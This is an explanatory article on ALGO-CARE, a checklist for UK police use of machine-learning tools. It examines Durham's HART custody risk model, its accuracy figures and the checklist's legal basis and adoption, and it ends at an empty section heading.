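# ALGO-CARE: a checklist for police use of algorithmic decision tools

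## What was the Durham tool, and why did it lead to a checklist?

ALGO-CARE is a checklist of legal and practical questions for British police forces that build, buy or use machine-learning tools. These tools work out their rules from past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The letters stand for Advisory, Lawful, Granularity, Ownership, Challengeable, Accuracy, Responsible and Explainable. Marion Oswald and Jamie Grace, two academics who work on law and information, wrote it with Sheena Urwin, head of criminal justice at Durham Constabulary, and Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, endorsed it in 2018.

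The checklist grew out of one case, Durham police's use of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to forecast whether a person in custody would offend again. Barnes developed the model with the force and Urwin tested it, so two of the checklist's four authors had helped bring the tool into service. They knew well where such a tool goes wrong, but they also had a stake in its reputation.

### The custody officer's decision

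After an arrest in England and Wales, a custody officer chooses among no further action, bail, detention, prosecution, and an "out-of-court disposal", which deals with the offence without a trial. In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, a master's thesis that Barnes supervised, Urwin (2016) wrote that officers' written guidance at the time was a "gravity matrix", which graded the seriousness of the current offence but did not estimate what the suspect might do later. Urwin knew of no evidence that forces routinely used it.

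Durham wanted a forecast largely because of Checkpoint, its programme offering some offenders an alternative to prosecution. The Law Gazette explained the difficulty of choosing candidates. A place on Checkpoint is wasted on someone who was never going to reoffend, a second chance for someone who goes on to rape or murder would be a disaster, and custody officers tended to play safe. HART sorted suspects into three bands, according to what it forecast for the next two years:

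- **High risk:** a new serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence.
- **Moderate risk:** a new offence, but not a serious one.
- **Low risk:** no new offence.

Only suspects in the moderate band were eligible for Checkpoint. According to Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)* to a parliamentary committee, a person who completed the programme received no criminal conviction, so a forecast of high instead of moderate could deny a suspect this way of avoiding one.

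### How HART reached a forecast

HART was a random forest, a method that combines the forecasts of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts a suspect into one of the three bands through a series of questions, such as whether he is under 25 or has more than three earlier arrests. The developers built 509 trees from about 104,000 custody events that Durham recorded between 2008 and 2012, and trained each tree on a different random selection of cases and predictors. For a new suspect, each tree predicted one band, and the band predicted by the most trees became the forecast.

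The vote could be very close. For one suspect in Urwin's thesis, 198 trees voted low risk, 196 moderate and 115 high, so the forecast was low risk by a margin of two votes. Police later arrested the same person for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm, though a court acquitted them. An officer who sees only the label "low" cannot know that the vote was so close.

Most of the 34 predictors came from the suspect's offending history: the number of earlier offences of each kind, the age at the first offence and the years since the last. HART also used the suspect's age, gender and the number of intelligence reports the police held on them. It counted these reports regardless of their content or reliability. In the 2013 data, people in the low band had an average of fewer than two reports, and people in the high band had about 71.

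Two predictors described where the suspect lived. One was the first half of the home postcode, and the other was a "Mosaic" code, a commercial classification of neighbourhoods that Durham bought from the data company Experian. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, an article by a group that wants such tools banned, lists some of the categories, including "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". In a submission to Parliament, reported in the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*, HART's developers said that a postcode had no direct effect and counted only in combination with the other predictors. But much the same is true of any predictor in a random forest, and a predictor that works in combination still affects forecasts. A 2017 study of HART, quoted by Fair Trials, acknowledged a more serious problem. If police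 concentrate on the postcodes with the highest forecasts, they make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version of the model. According to Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing*, the force was removing some of the postcode information.

HART also lacked a lot of information that an officer could look up. It used Durham's own records and had no access to the Police National Computer or the Police National Database, so it might classify a man with a long history of violence in another county as low risk.

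The last design choice was how heavily to weigh each kind of error, which the builders of a random forest can decide in advance. For Durham the worst error was a false negative, in which a person forecast as lower risk commits a serious offence, especially if HART had placed them in the low band. To get fewer of these, the force accepted more false positives, people wrongly forecast as high risk. Durham thus deliberately had HART overestimate risk. In the 2013 test, HART placed 18.5% of cases in the high band, while a serious offence followed in 11.9% of all cases. A police force can defend that policy, but it disadvantaged the suspects whom HART wrongly placed in the high band.

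### What 98%, 88% and 62.8% measure

HART's developers first estimated its accuracy from the construction data, testing each tree on cases held back from building it. HART put 68.5% of these cases in the right band. Urwin then ran the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which had been used to build it, and compared each forecast with what happened over the next two years. Overall accuracy fell to 62.8%. Among people whose actual outcome was high risk, the share HART had placed in the high band fell from 72.6% to 52.7%.

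Some loss of accuracy is normal when a model is tested on new data. Urwin pointed to a random forest for American probationers that lost 8.3 percentage points in the same kind of test, and to a rise in recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham after 2012. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, call the overall drop "modest", which is fair. The 20-point drop in the high-risk group matters more for a tool meant to pick out dangerous people, because it means HART missed nearly half of them. They also call the validation independent, which is true of the data but not of the evaluators, since Urwin worked for the force and Barnes's code produced both the model and the validation set.

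Urwin's results for 2013, as percentages of all the custody events, were these:

| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 | 18.49 |
| Moderate | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 | 50.95 |
| Low | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 | 30.55 |

The correct forecasts, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, make up 62.8% of all forecasts. About 1,820 cases were false positives, meaning that the forecast was high but no serious offence followed. Only 33.8% of high forecasts were correct. About 830 cases were false negatives, in which a serious offence followed a moderate or low forecast.

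The BBC reported that low-risk forecasts were accurate 98% of the time and high-risk forecasts 88% of the time. Both numbers match the table if forecasts that were wrong by a single band count as accurate. A serious offence followed 2.4% of the low forecasts, so about 98% were right or wrong by only one band. No offence of any kind followed 12.1% of the high forecasts, so the same was true of about 88% of those. If "accurate" means that the forecast came true, the figures are 78.6% for low and 33.8% for high.

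No serious offence followed 88% of all custody events in 2013, so a rule that labelled everybody low risk would have scored 88% on the same measure. HART's 98% was ten points higher.

The table only partly supports the statement in Urwin's abstract that Durham could be 98% sure that the worst case would not happen. This holds only for people in the low band, where 108 serious outcomes occurred. Around 730 occurred in the moderate band, nearly one in ten of the people there, and this was the band Durham had in mind for Checkpoint.

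The follow-up relied on Durham's own custody records, so what it counted as offences were in practice arrests in Durham. Urwin examined three of the 108 cases in which a serious outcome followed a low forecast. In two of them the police took no further action after the arrest, and the third was the acquittal mentioned above. Three cases prove little about the other 105. Still, HART learned from arrests and so forecasts arrests, and some of the forecasts counted as errors may have concerned people who did nothing.

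### HART against the custody officers

None of these figures shows whether HART predicted better than the officers it was meant to help. Durham set up a sensible test of this, in which officers said, without seeing HART's forecast, whether they expected each suspect to be arrested again within two years and whether the arrest would be for a serious offence.

Urwin had 888 such pairs from the autumn of 2016. The officer and the model agreed in 56% of them. Officers put 6% of suspects in the high band, while HART put 15% there. When HART forecast high risk, the officer agreed only about one time in ten. Urwin suggested that officers avoid both extremes because a mistake there has the worst consequences. She could not tell which forecasts were right, because the two years had not yet passed.

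A preliminary answer came in January 2022, when *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported Barnes's comparison for people detained between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. The gap was wider for low forecasts, of which 78.8% of HART's came true against 66.5% of the officers'. For people who returned to custody for a serious offence, the article gives figures of 89.8% for HART and 81.2% for officers. Officers rarely used the high band, so the second figure is very unlikely to mean that they had put 81.2% of those people in it. The figures may also count moderate forecasts. Barnes's full study had no publication date at that point, so the comparison rests on a press account of an interim report.

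Blind guessing among three risk bands would be right about a third of the time, so Fair Trials was wrong to call HART's 53.8% accuracy no better than flipping a coin. A fairer comparison is with a rule that called every suspect moderate, which would have been right in 48% of cases in 2013. If the mix of outcomes stayed roughly the same, both HART and the officers beat that rule by only about five percentage points. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies to support the view that such tools generally outperform unstructured human judgement. In Durham, HART was more accurate than the officers by 1.6 percentage points.

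Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project ended. According to Thompson's report, the force said it stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model so that it complied with ethical and legal oversight. Fair Trials later obtained figures under freedom of information law showing that Durham had used HART to assess 12,200 people some 22,000 times. The group dates this use from 2016 to 2021, which conflicts with the force's own end date. Not every assessment influenced a decision, because officers did not see the forecasts in the first phase. In 2017 Urwin told the BBC that she expected the tool to go live within two or three months.

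### From the tool to the checklist

Before they wrote about HART, Oswald and Grace sent freedom-of-information requests to every UK police force in February 2016, asking whether it used algorithmic methods to analyse intelligence. *Intelligence, policing and the use of algorithmic analysis* (2016) reports 43 responses, covering 45 forces. Six of the responses (14%) were positive. These six described the purposes in general terms, such as assessing risk or linking people known to the force, and three did not say who had created the algorithms.

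The 14% probably understates police use of algorithms, because some forces withheld information on security grounds and the question covered only intelligence. The six forces do not include Kent, although the same article names it as a user of PredPol, a commercial product that forecasts where crimes will happen. They also do not include Durham, where researchers installed HART in the middle of that year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*.

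In April 2017, Oswald and Urwin set out the first working version of ALGO-CARE in *Written evidence*, their submission to a parliamentary inquiry on algorithms in decision-making. They thought existing general principles for AI were too vague for people who had to run a tool day to day, so they turned legal duties into questions that a police force could answer. They were responding in part to a recent US case, in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose maker kept its calculations secret, when sentencing Eric Loomis. Oswald and Urwin doubted that the UK's highest court would accept this.

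The rest came from Durham. HART's data left out important facts that an officer would often know, so the officer had to be free to overrule the model. The law requires that freedom anyway, because it forbids officials to follow a rule or a score instead of judging the individual case, a fault that public lawyers call fettering discretion. HART also showed how hard it is to check such a tool once people act on its forecasts. Suppose an officer thinks a suspect is high risk, the model forecasts low risk, and the force always acts on the more worrying view. If the suspect then goes to prison, he cannot reoffend during the sentence, and nobody learns which forecast was right.

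Grace and Barnes joined as co-authors of the longer paper. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2017), posted as a preprint on 5 September, combined the account of HART and its validation with a legal analysis based on judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. It also proposed an "experimental" version of the proportionality test for unproven tools. The proportionality test asks whether an interference with someone's rights is justified by its aim and goes no further than needed. The checklist changed little between April and the team's later summary of the research, which added a question about whether "broad-brush" grouping of data could produce bias. The article, published in *Information & Communications Technology Law* in 2018, also argues that some decisions affect people's welfare so heavily that algorithms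 should not influence them at all, even with a checklist.

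## What does each part of ALGO-CARE ask, and on what legal grounds?

The checklist is a table with one row of questions for each letter, followed by a second table of explanatory notes. Oswald and Urwin meant it for any policing tool that uses machine learning and may affect people, and suggested that forces use it alongside their privacy and equality assessments. Most of the questions are based on duties that already bound the police in 2017 under public law, human rights law or data protection law. In October 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, reprinted the checklist in an annex to its *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics*. The wording had changed only slightly by then.

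### Advisory

A force has to say whether the tool only gives advice, whether a human officer still makes the decision, and what other decisions by officers will make the outcome more objective. The legal ground is the rule against fettering discretion, and a court can quash a decision that breaks it. Oswald and Urwin therefore wanted custody officers to be free to override HART "both in theory and in practice", and to record their reasons for doing so.

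HART formally passes because officers kept all their options. But the recording rule requires officers to write an explanation only when they override the model, which gives a busy officer a reason to follow it. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, partly addressed this problem by arguing that the reasons for a decision should also show why an officer followed a recommendation they disagreed with.

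In *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, the public lawyers Yeung and Harkens (2023) doubt that keeping a tool "advisory" protects anyone much. They point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own. They expect officers to follow a recommendation when they have heavy workloads, little time and no clear idea of how it was produced. Their evidence comes partly from aviation, and they have no data on what Durham's officers did after seeing a forecast.

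A different problem is that custody officers might use forecasts inconsistently. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk score, cites research from Virginia in which judges varied widely in whether and how they followed algorithmic recommendations. If custody officers behaved like those judges, the same forecast could decide one suspect's case and be ignored in another's.

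Durham's comparison of officers and model cannot show which of these happened, because the officers made their own predictions without seeing HART's. A better test would have compared officers' decisions with and without a forecast. The force could have run one, since it planned to use HART in a random selection of cases, according to ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements*. The results reported in the press in 2022 were about accuracy.

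Calling a tool "advisory" thus establishes who is legally responsible for a decision, but not how far the score influenced it. Under the checklist's notes, forces should consider whether a supposedly advisory tool has undue influence in practice, but the notes include no way to measure this. By contrast, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, want much closer regulation of any system that could harm people's rights, whether it makes decisions or only supports them.

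Data protection law does treat the two differently. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police could make a fully automated decision with a serious adverse effect on someone only if a law required or authorised it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, police may now automate such decisions unless they rely on sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or biometric identification, in which case they still need legal authority or the person's explicit consent. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. A force can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a human promptly reconsiders the decision. While the bill was before Parliament, Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* (2025) criticised it for weakening an already imperfect limit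 on automation.

The 2025 Act also counts a decision as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". HART would fall outside these rules as long as officers actually exercised judgement. If they routinely adopted its forecasts, the rules could apply. Durham would then have had to consider whether a neighbourhood code such as "Asian Heritage" amounted to data about ethnicity.

### Lawful

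Under "Lawful", a police force must identify the policing purpose that justifies the tool and show that any intrusion on privacy is necessary and proportionate. It must also show that it obtained the data lawfully, that the tool complies with national guidance, and that the tool will improve on current practice.

The main ground is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference must have a basis in law and be proportionate. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation cites the *Bridges* case of 2020, about live facial recognition in South Wales, on the first requirement. The Court of Appeal held that where no statute specifically governs a technology, the police need a published policy for it, which may be local. Yeung and Harkens address the second requirement by describing a Dutch court's ruling against SyRI, a system that combined government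 records to flag possible welfare fraud. The court accepted that the state could use data-driven tools against fraud, but found SyRI disproportionately intrusive.

HART had a clear purpose, but it could not comply with national guidance on such tools because none existed. Oswald and Urwin were still asking the College of Policing to write it. Durham also could not show that HART was an improvement, because nobody yet knew whether the model predicted better than the officers.

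Oswald and colleagues propose "experimental" proportionality because a court cannot weigh a new tool's benefit against its intrusion on rights while the benefit is still unknown. They argue that police are under pressure to do more with less and to spot threats early, that existing decisions are themselves "clouded", and that algorithms could make decisions more consistent through better use of data. They conclude that the law should permit an unproven tool if the force controls its use, limits it in time and combines it with other safeguards against opacity, including ALGO-CARE. *The Covid-19 Contact Tracing App In England and ‘Experimental Proportionality’* (Oswald and Grace, 2021) later developed the idea into a five-stage test for the NHS app.

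An obvious objection is that suspects bear the risk of the experiment without having volunteered. Yeung and Harkens do not name experimental proportionality, but their position conflicts with it. Nobody had systematically evaluated whether HART served its purpose, and they think this matters constitutionally because such tools interfere with rights. They argue that a force should not use a tool unless it can demonstrate that the tool complies with the law.

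Oswald and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that critics should not demand an accuracy from algorithms that nobody achieves in practice. Suspects already bear the risk of an officer's unaided judgement, which Durham had not validated either. The comparison is fair, but it does not show that the force had to expose anyone to the new risk to learn about it. Durham could have kept the forecasts hidden, as it did in the first phase, and waited two years to see whether the forecasts or the officers were right. Live use is necessary only for learning how a forecast affects officers' decisions. The review also has to come early enough to influence how the tool is used, and Durham's preliminary comparison appeared sixteen months after the force had stopped using it.

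The ALGO-CARE paper argues that algorithms, even experimental ones, should not be used for some decisions, such as those that may affect the right to life under Article 2 of the Convention or the fundamentals of a fair trial. It also questions whether a force could ever justify using certain data, such as ethnic origin, as an input.

The right-to-life exclusion is hard to apply, because Article 2 can require police to protect someone from a real and immediate threat to life, and many risk assessments concern such threats. Oswald and Urwin thought a trustworthy tool might help with difficult judgements of risk, and mentioned "Clare's Law", under which police can warn a person about a partner's violent past. Some of those warnings could save a life. HART forecast murder, among other offences. The checklist does not list the excluded decisions, so a force that reads only the table will find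 just the general questions about necessity and proportionality.

### Granularity

Granularity concerns the level of detail in the data and in the result. Forces should ask whether broad groupings could produce bias, whether the data are sound, how often to refresh them, and how much "averaging or blurring" has already gone into an input, with postcode averages as the checklist's example.

The half-postcode that HART used covers thousands of homes, so its forecasts for two people with the same record could differ only because of their neighbours. The 2017 study of HART that Fair Trials quotes conceded that predictors such as postcode "could be viewed as indirectly related to measures of community deprivation". The Mosaic code was even harder for Durham to assess, because Experian had done the grouping before the force bought the code.

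The law requires public bodies to take account of relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. A neighbourhood average may reveal too little about the suspect in custody to be relevant. Averaging can also disadvantage an ethnic group even if no one mentions that group.

The output was also coarse, because the three labels did not show how close the vote among the trees had been. The model was already out of date and needed refreshing when researchers installed HART in 2016, because its training data ended in 2012.

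### Ownership

The Ownership questions are mostly about contracts. They cover who owns the algorithm and the data, whether the force can see, change and disclose the source code, who will maintain the tool and keep it secure, and whether any clause prevents outsiders from evaluating it. Oswald and Urwin wanted suppliers to disclose a tool's workings in enough detail for an opponent's expert to investigate them, and to provide an expert witness if the force needed one. A force that has bought a tool it can't inspect can't explain or defend a forecast if a defendant challenges it in court.

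The notes also raise the possibility of making open-source software the default. Access to source code would help outsiders check a tool for errors and bias, although Oswald and Urwin accept that code alone does not make a tool understandable. As an example of public ownership, Oswald describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child protection staff in Pennsylvania. Allegheny County owns the tool and has published its workings. Before it came into use, lawyers, parents and former foster children questioned its designers at public meetings.

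HART did fairly well here because Durham built it with academics who published their method. Its weak point was again Mosaic, whose postcode data Oswald and Urwin name as third-party data that a public body needs to secure rights to.

### Challengeable

A force must explain how it will audit the tool once it is running, for example to find bias. It must also explain how it will notify people when the tool informs what happens to them in the criminal justice system. According to the notes, the force should also consider telling the person's lawyer.

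Oswald and Urwin are firmer in their commentary than in the table. They accept secrecy about the detailed workings of an investigative tool. But they say that when a tool helps decide on an out-of-court disposal, the suspect or their lawyer should receive information about its use, because of the right to a fair hearing under Article 6. HART was used this way, so on their view Durham should have told suspects that a model had helped determine whether they could join Checkpoint.

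*Loomis* and *Doody* differ on how much a person needs to know. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court attached cautions to the use of COMPAS but did not require its maker to reveal the calculations. It thought it was enough that Loomis could "review and challenge the resulting risk scores". In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working" when he set minimum terms for prisoners serving life. Oswald and Urwin infer that an English court would expect the same explanation of an algorithm in a similar role. A prisoner who knows the reasoning behind a score can show that it depends on a mistake, instead of only denying that he is dangerous.

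*Doody* does not settle whether police must give reasons for decisions made with algorithmic tools. As Oswald acknowledges, English courts have never imposed a general duty to give reasons, and the case for one is strongest where liberty is at stake. A custody officer's choice of disposal affects liberty much less than setting a life prisoner's minimum term. Oswald's better argument relies on a later case in which Lord Carnwath said that the content of the duty should not depend on the procedure used. On that view, if an officer must give reasons, using an algorithm does not justify giving less detailed ones.

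Natural justice also requires that people know the "gist" of the case against them in time to answer it. For a risk score, Oswald suggests disclosing the factors that most affected it. A suspect in Durham might then have learned that the number of intelligence reports counted against him, and replied that HART included them regardless of reliability. Police would often resist disclosing even that number. The checklist could allow this, because it calls for notification only "as appropriate".

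Yeung and Harkens want a firmer rule. Data protection law gives people a right to contest fully automated decisions, and they would extend that right to anyone seriously harmed by an algorithm's recommendation.

### Accuracy

Forces must check that the tool's specification matches the policing aim, validate its accuracy periodically, consider what happens when a forecast is wrong, and justify the percentages of false positives and false negatives. Staff with suitable expertise should run it.

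HART's specification is open to challenge because the tool was trained on arrest data, while Durham wanted to predict offending. Yeung and Harkens consider this a legal defect as well as a statistical one. Police do not charge everyone they arrest, courts do not convict everyone charged, and many crimes lead to no arrest. If an official has to judge whether someone will commit a crime, a forecast of arrest may be legally irrelevant. They argue that Durham should at least have called HART an arrest predictor.

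They also object to the balance of errors. Durham considered it worse to label a dangerous person harmless than to label a harmless person dangerous. Yeung and Harkens reply that criminal justice rests on the opposite preference, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent, so in their view HART violated the presumption of innocence. The argument is persuasive for their main example, detention before trial, where a false positive means someone loses their liberty. It is weaker for Checkpoint, because a person wrongly forecast as high risk lost a chance to avoid prosecution, but the prosecution still had to prove guilt in any trial.

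A more damaging criticism, made in a footnote to the same article, is that the error Durham most wanted to avoid, mistaking a high-risk person for a low-risk one, had no effect on eligibility for Checkpoint, because only moderate-risk suspects could join. Eligibility was affected only by errors that put people into the moderate band or kept them out of it. In about 16% of all cases in the 2013 test, HART forecast high or low risk for suspects who went on to commit only lesser offences, and so would have wrongly excluded them. In another 5%, it forecast moderate risk for suspects who went on to commit a serious offence. Durham's caution may have reduced the second group while enlarging the first. A force answering the Accuracy questions properly would have had to defend that trade-off, rather than the general principle that missing a dangerous person is the worse error.

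### Responsible

A force should ask whether the tool is fair, transparent, accountable, ethical and in the public interest, and whether the force reviews the tool alongside its other technology. These questions are the vaguest in the checklist and are meant to go beyond legal compliance. The notes recommend an ethics committee with independent members.

Fairness does have a legal side, however, because the Equality Act 2010 obliges public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Yeung and Harkens report that the Information Commissioner's Office found that the Metropolitan Police had failed in this duty with its Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members that disproportionately singled out black men.

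For HART, the notes pointed to an existing body, the Cleveland and Durham Joint External Ethics Committee. Independence was an issue because two of the people who wrote the checklist were closely involved with the tool. Yeung and Harkens write that they do not understand why the 2018 article declared no potential conflict of interest.

### Explainable

The 2017 version asks for information about the tool's decision rules and the effect of each factor on the result, "in a similar way to a gravity matrix". It also asks whether the force can call on a data scientist to explain and justify the tool, as it would call on a forensic pathologist.

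HART could not meet the first demand literally. In a gravity matrix, an officer can see how each circumstance makes an offence more or less serious. HART had over 4.2 million decision points, about 8,250 per tree, and each depended on the ones before it. Being under 25 might raise the forecast for one suspect and make no difference for another, so the factors had no fixed weights to disclose. Oswald and colleagues say that Durham could publish the whole model, but that readers would need enormous time and effort to understand it and the scope for misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation would be "vast".

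The builders of a random forest can still partly explain its forecasts. They can rank its predictors by average influence, report how the trees voted, and test how a forecast changes when one fact about the suspect changes. These methods do not show every step the model took to reach a forecast, but the law does not require that. Oswald cites case law requiring reasons to be intelligible and adequate, and to leave no substantial doubt about whether the decision was lawful. The officer has to meet this standard, and can do so by recording the forecast, what seemed to drive it and how much weight it received.

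Oswald also considers whether this holds algorithms to a higher standard than people, since patients accept a doctor's advice without a full account of the reasoning. Oswald answers that doctors are trained, certified and subject to continuing oversight, and that patients can legally challenge the outcome.

Yeung and Harkens raise the deeper problem that machine learning finds correlations without establishing causes. A shop can profit from a pattern it does not understand, and a wrong guess does the customer little harm, but a police force uses the pattern to decide how to treat someone. An officer could accurately report that a postcode had raised a suspect's forecast risk and still be unable to explain why it should.

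### What changed by 2021

Most of the questions in the 2021 annex match those of 2017 almost word for word. These are the changes of substance:

| Part | 2017 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | Asks whether a fully automated decision is justified; data protection rights "may" then apply | Drops the question; the rights "will" apply |
| Lawful | The answers inform a "go/no-go" decision | They inform "a decision to implement the tool"; forces must also complete data protection, human rights and equality assessments |
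| Granularity | Forces justify a precautionary approach to false negatives | They justify a precautionary approach to "trade-offs" in general |
| Responsible | Names two ethics committees as models | Names none; forces should brief police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee them (previously under Explainable) |
| Explainable | "Appropriate" information, as with a gravity matrix | "Appropriate and intelligible" information, with no comparison |

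The new wording under Explainable is more realistic for a model like HART. The change under Lawful is a small loss, because "go/no-go" reminded forces that the answer could be no. The guidance around the annex makes up for some of this. In it, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation tells forces to check whether a tool in use has changed how officers behave or decide, and to plan an independent evaluation of controversial tools. This advice would have helped with HART, where nobody published findings on whether the tool had changed officers' behaviour or decisions.

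Neither version sets a minimum accuracy, a maximum false positive rate or a number of questions that a force must answer satisfactorily before using a tool. About a third of HART's high-risk forecasts came true in the 2013 test, and Durham could have declared that acceptable without contradicting the checklist. There are also no penalties, so a force that answers badly or skips the checklist faces legal consequences only if it breaches one of the underlying duties.

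Yeung and Harkens would make proof of legal compliance a condition of use. They would also require a public register of how each tool's builders balanced its errors and who made that choice. They do not propose a single figure for all tools, which would hardly suit both a tool that ranks burglary reports and one that affects prosecution.

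## Who adopted ALGO-CARE, and what is its status now?

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) endorsed ALGO-CARE in 2018, but the NPCC cannot make law, so no police force had to use the checklist. *ALGOCARE* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), the checklist's entry on a police standards platform, attributes the endorsement to the NPCC's lead for data analytics and its Business Change Council.

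A force could still have bound itself by publishing ALGO-CARE as its policy, because English public law generally expects a public body to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. If the force had then ignored the checklist, a suspect could have raised that in judicial review.

### A "national standard"?

Grace, who taught law at Sheffield Hallam University, gave the strongest description of the endorsement. In *How we’re making algorithm policing safer and fairer*, published on the university's website, Grace (2019) wrote that the NPCC had taken on ALGO-CARE as "the national standard across the UK" and that all national algorithmic tools should use it from then on.

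Sheffield Hallam University submitted *Improving Fairness and Equality in the Use of Police Intelligence Records* to the 2021 exercise that graded British academic research. The submission describes ALGO-CARE as "a model of best practice" for police forces regulating themselves, and as an "advisory standard". The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation called it "a research-based guide" in 2021.

These milder descriptions fit the facts better, since nobody had to meet the supposed standard. Grace's "should" also applied only to national tools, so it did not cover tools that a single force built for itself, such as Durham's HART. But NPCC representatives quoted in the submission said ALGO-CARE was still the only product that the Business Change Council had endorsed and circulated at the time.

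The entry on the standards platform lists the four authors, not the NPCC, as the authoring body, and gives the checklist's status as "live". The latest review listed, from September 2021, found the checklist still current, but it predates all the national AI guidance of 2023 to 2026.

### Who took it up

Sheffield Hallam University lists nine of the 43 police forces in England and Wales as having built ALGO-CARE into their projects or oversight: Avon and Somerset, Durham, Essex, Kent, Lancashire, North Wales, West Midlands, West Yorkshire and Wiltshire. Durham had helped to write the checklist. The list is part of the university's own case that its research has been influential. The university gives some detail about West Midlands and Essex, but says only that the other seven used ALGO-CARE in machine-learning or AI projects.

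Grace also presented the checklist to about 30 police organisations, including the National Crime Agency and the College of Policing. Durham's head of criminal justice promoted it to forces in Europe, the Gulf, North America, Australia and New Zealand, though the submission names no foreign force that adopted it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, included ALGO-CARE in the advice for police in its data analytics toolkit, according to the submission. One of its managers called the toolkit and ALGO-CARE "complementary resources" that forces could use to demonstrate good practice. This support from a regulator is useful, but completing ALGO-CARE does not show that a force complies with data protection law.

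Parliament's praise was mostly for Durham. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI commended the force for going to "considerable lengths" in helping to develop the checklist, and so making its use of algorithms "open, fair and ethical". The committee was judging Durham's preparation, since nobody yet had results from HART's use in custody. That year the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had received evidence from Grace, recommended that the government publish a list of algorithms with significant effects on people. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life cited Grace when it wrote that public bodies must justify using an algorithm, consider whether its effect on people is necessary and proportionate, and show how it improves on the current system. These requirements are much the same as those under "Lawful" in ALGO-CARE.

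ALGO-CARE gained its most official status in October 2021, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation included it as an annex to guidance meant to give all forces "a standardised national approach". The Centre recommended that any force considering a machine-learning algorithm pay "specific attention" to the checklist's principles and questions. It meant the guidance to help supply the kind of policy that the *Bridges* judgment requires, and so fill a gap in the law, but ALGO-CARE remained a recommendation.

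### What the police have built since

In September 2023 all members of the NPCC approved the *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (NPCC, 2023), a firmer endorsement than ALGO-CARE had received. Everyone who develops or uses AI in policing "must give due regard" to the covenant's principles, which means they have to consider them, a weaker duty than having to comply. UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI* lists the principles as lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust use of AI, which chief constables and police and crime commissioners must ensure. Three of these principles are also parts of ALGO-CARE, but the NPCC's summary of the covenant does not mention the checklist.

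On 17 June 2025, the College of Policing published two sets of Authorised Professional Practice (APP), its official guidance to forces, along with separate guidance on AI. Oswald and Urwin had asked the College for national guidance eight years earlier.

The College of Policing's APP on data-driven technologies does not mention ALGO-CARE in its *Introduction* (2025) or its other chapters, *Engage*, *Evolve* and *Embed*. The introduction links to the 2021 guidance, for advice on setting up a working group, and to the standards platform. A project lead who followed either link could find the checklist, but would have no particular reason to look for it.

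The other APP covers data ethics. *Demystifying the adoption of AI in police forces across England & Wales* (2025), a report by the technology industry group techUK, summarises that APP's principles: humans should make the decisions, nobody should suffer discrimination, data use should be proportionate to the policing task, and forces should understand the biases in their data. These principles overlap with ALGO-CARE's questions about advice, lawfulness and granularity. The report's summary of current governance frameworks includes the covenant, both APPs and the newer documents, but not ALGO-CARE.

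The separate AI guidance comes closest to replacing the checklist. Its overview, *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (College of Policing, 2025), says the guidance creates no new obligations. It tells project leads to read the guidance with the APPs, the covenant, the NPCC's AI strategy, an AI playbook and a "Responsible AI checklist". *Selecting and working with suppliers* (College of Policing, 2025) calls the Responsible AI checklist "the recommended checklist" for assessing whether an AI technology is responsible. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had recommended ALGO-CARE for this purpose in machine-learning projects. The College has not announced that the Responsible AI checklist supersedes ALGO-CARE, which is still available to forces but is no longer the one they are told to use.

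The playbook came from a Home Office-funded team supporting the NPCC's lead on AI, according to the department's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, report that the playbook advises forces to work out which groups a tool could affect differently and to check for racial disparities. They find little in such guidance about how to do these evaluations, and write that forces rarely do them or share the results.

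### The Responsible AI checklist

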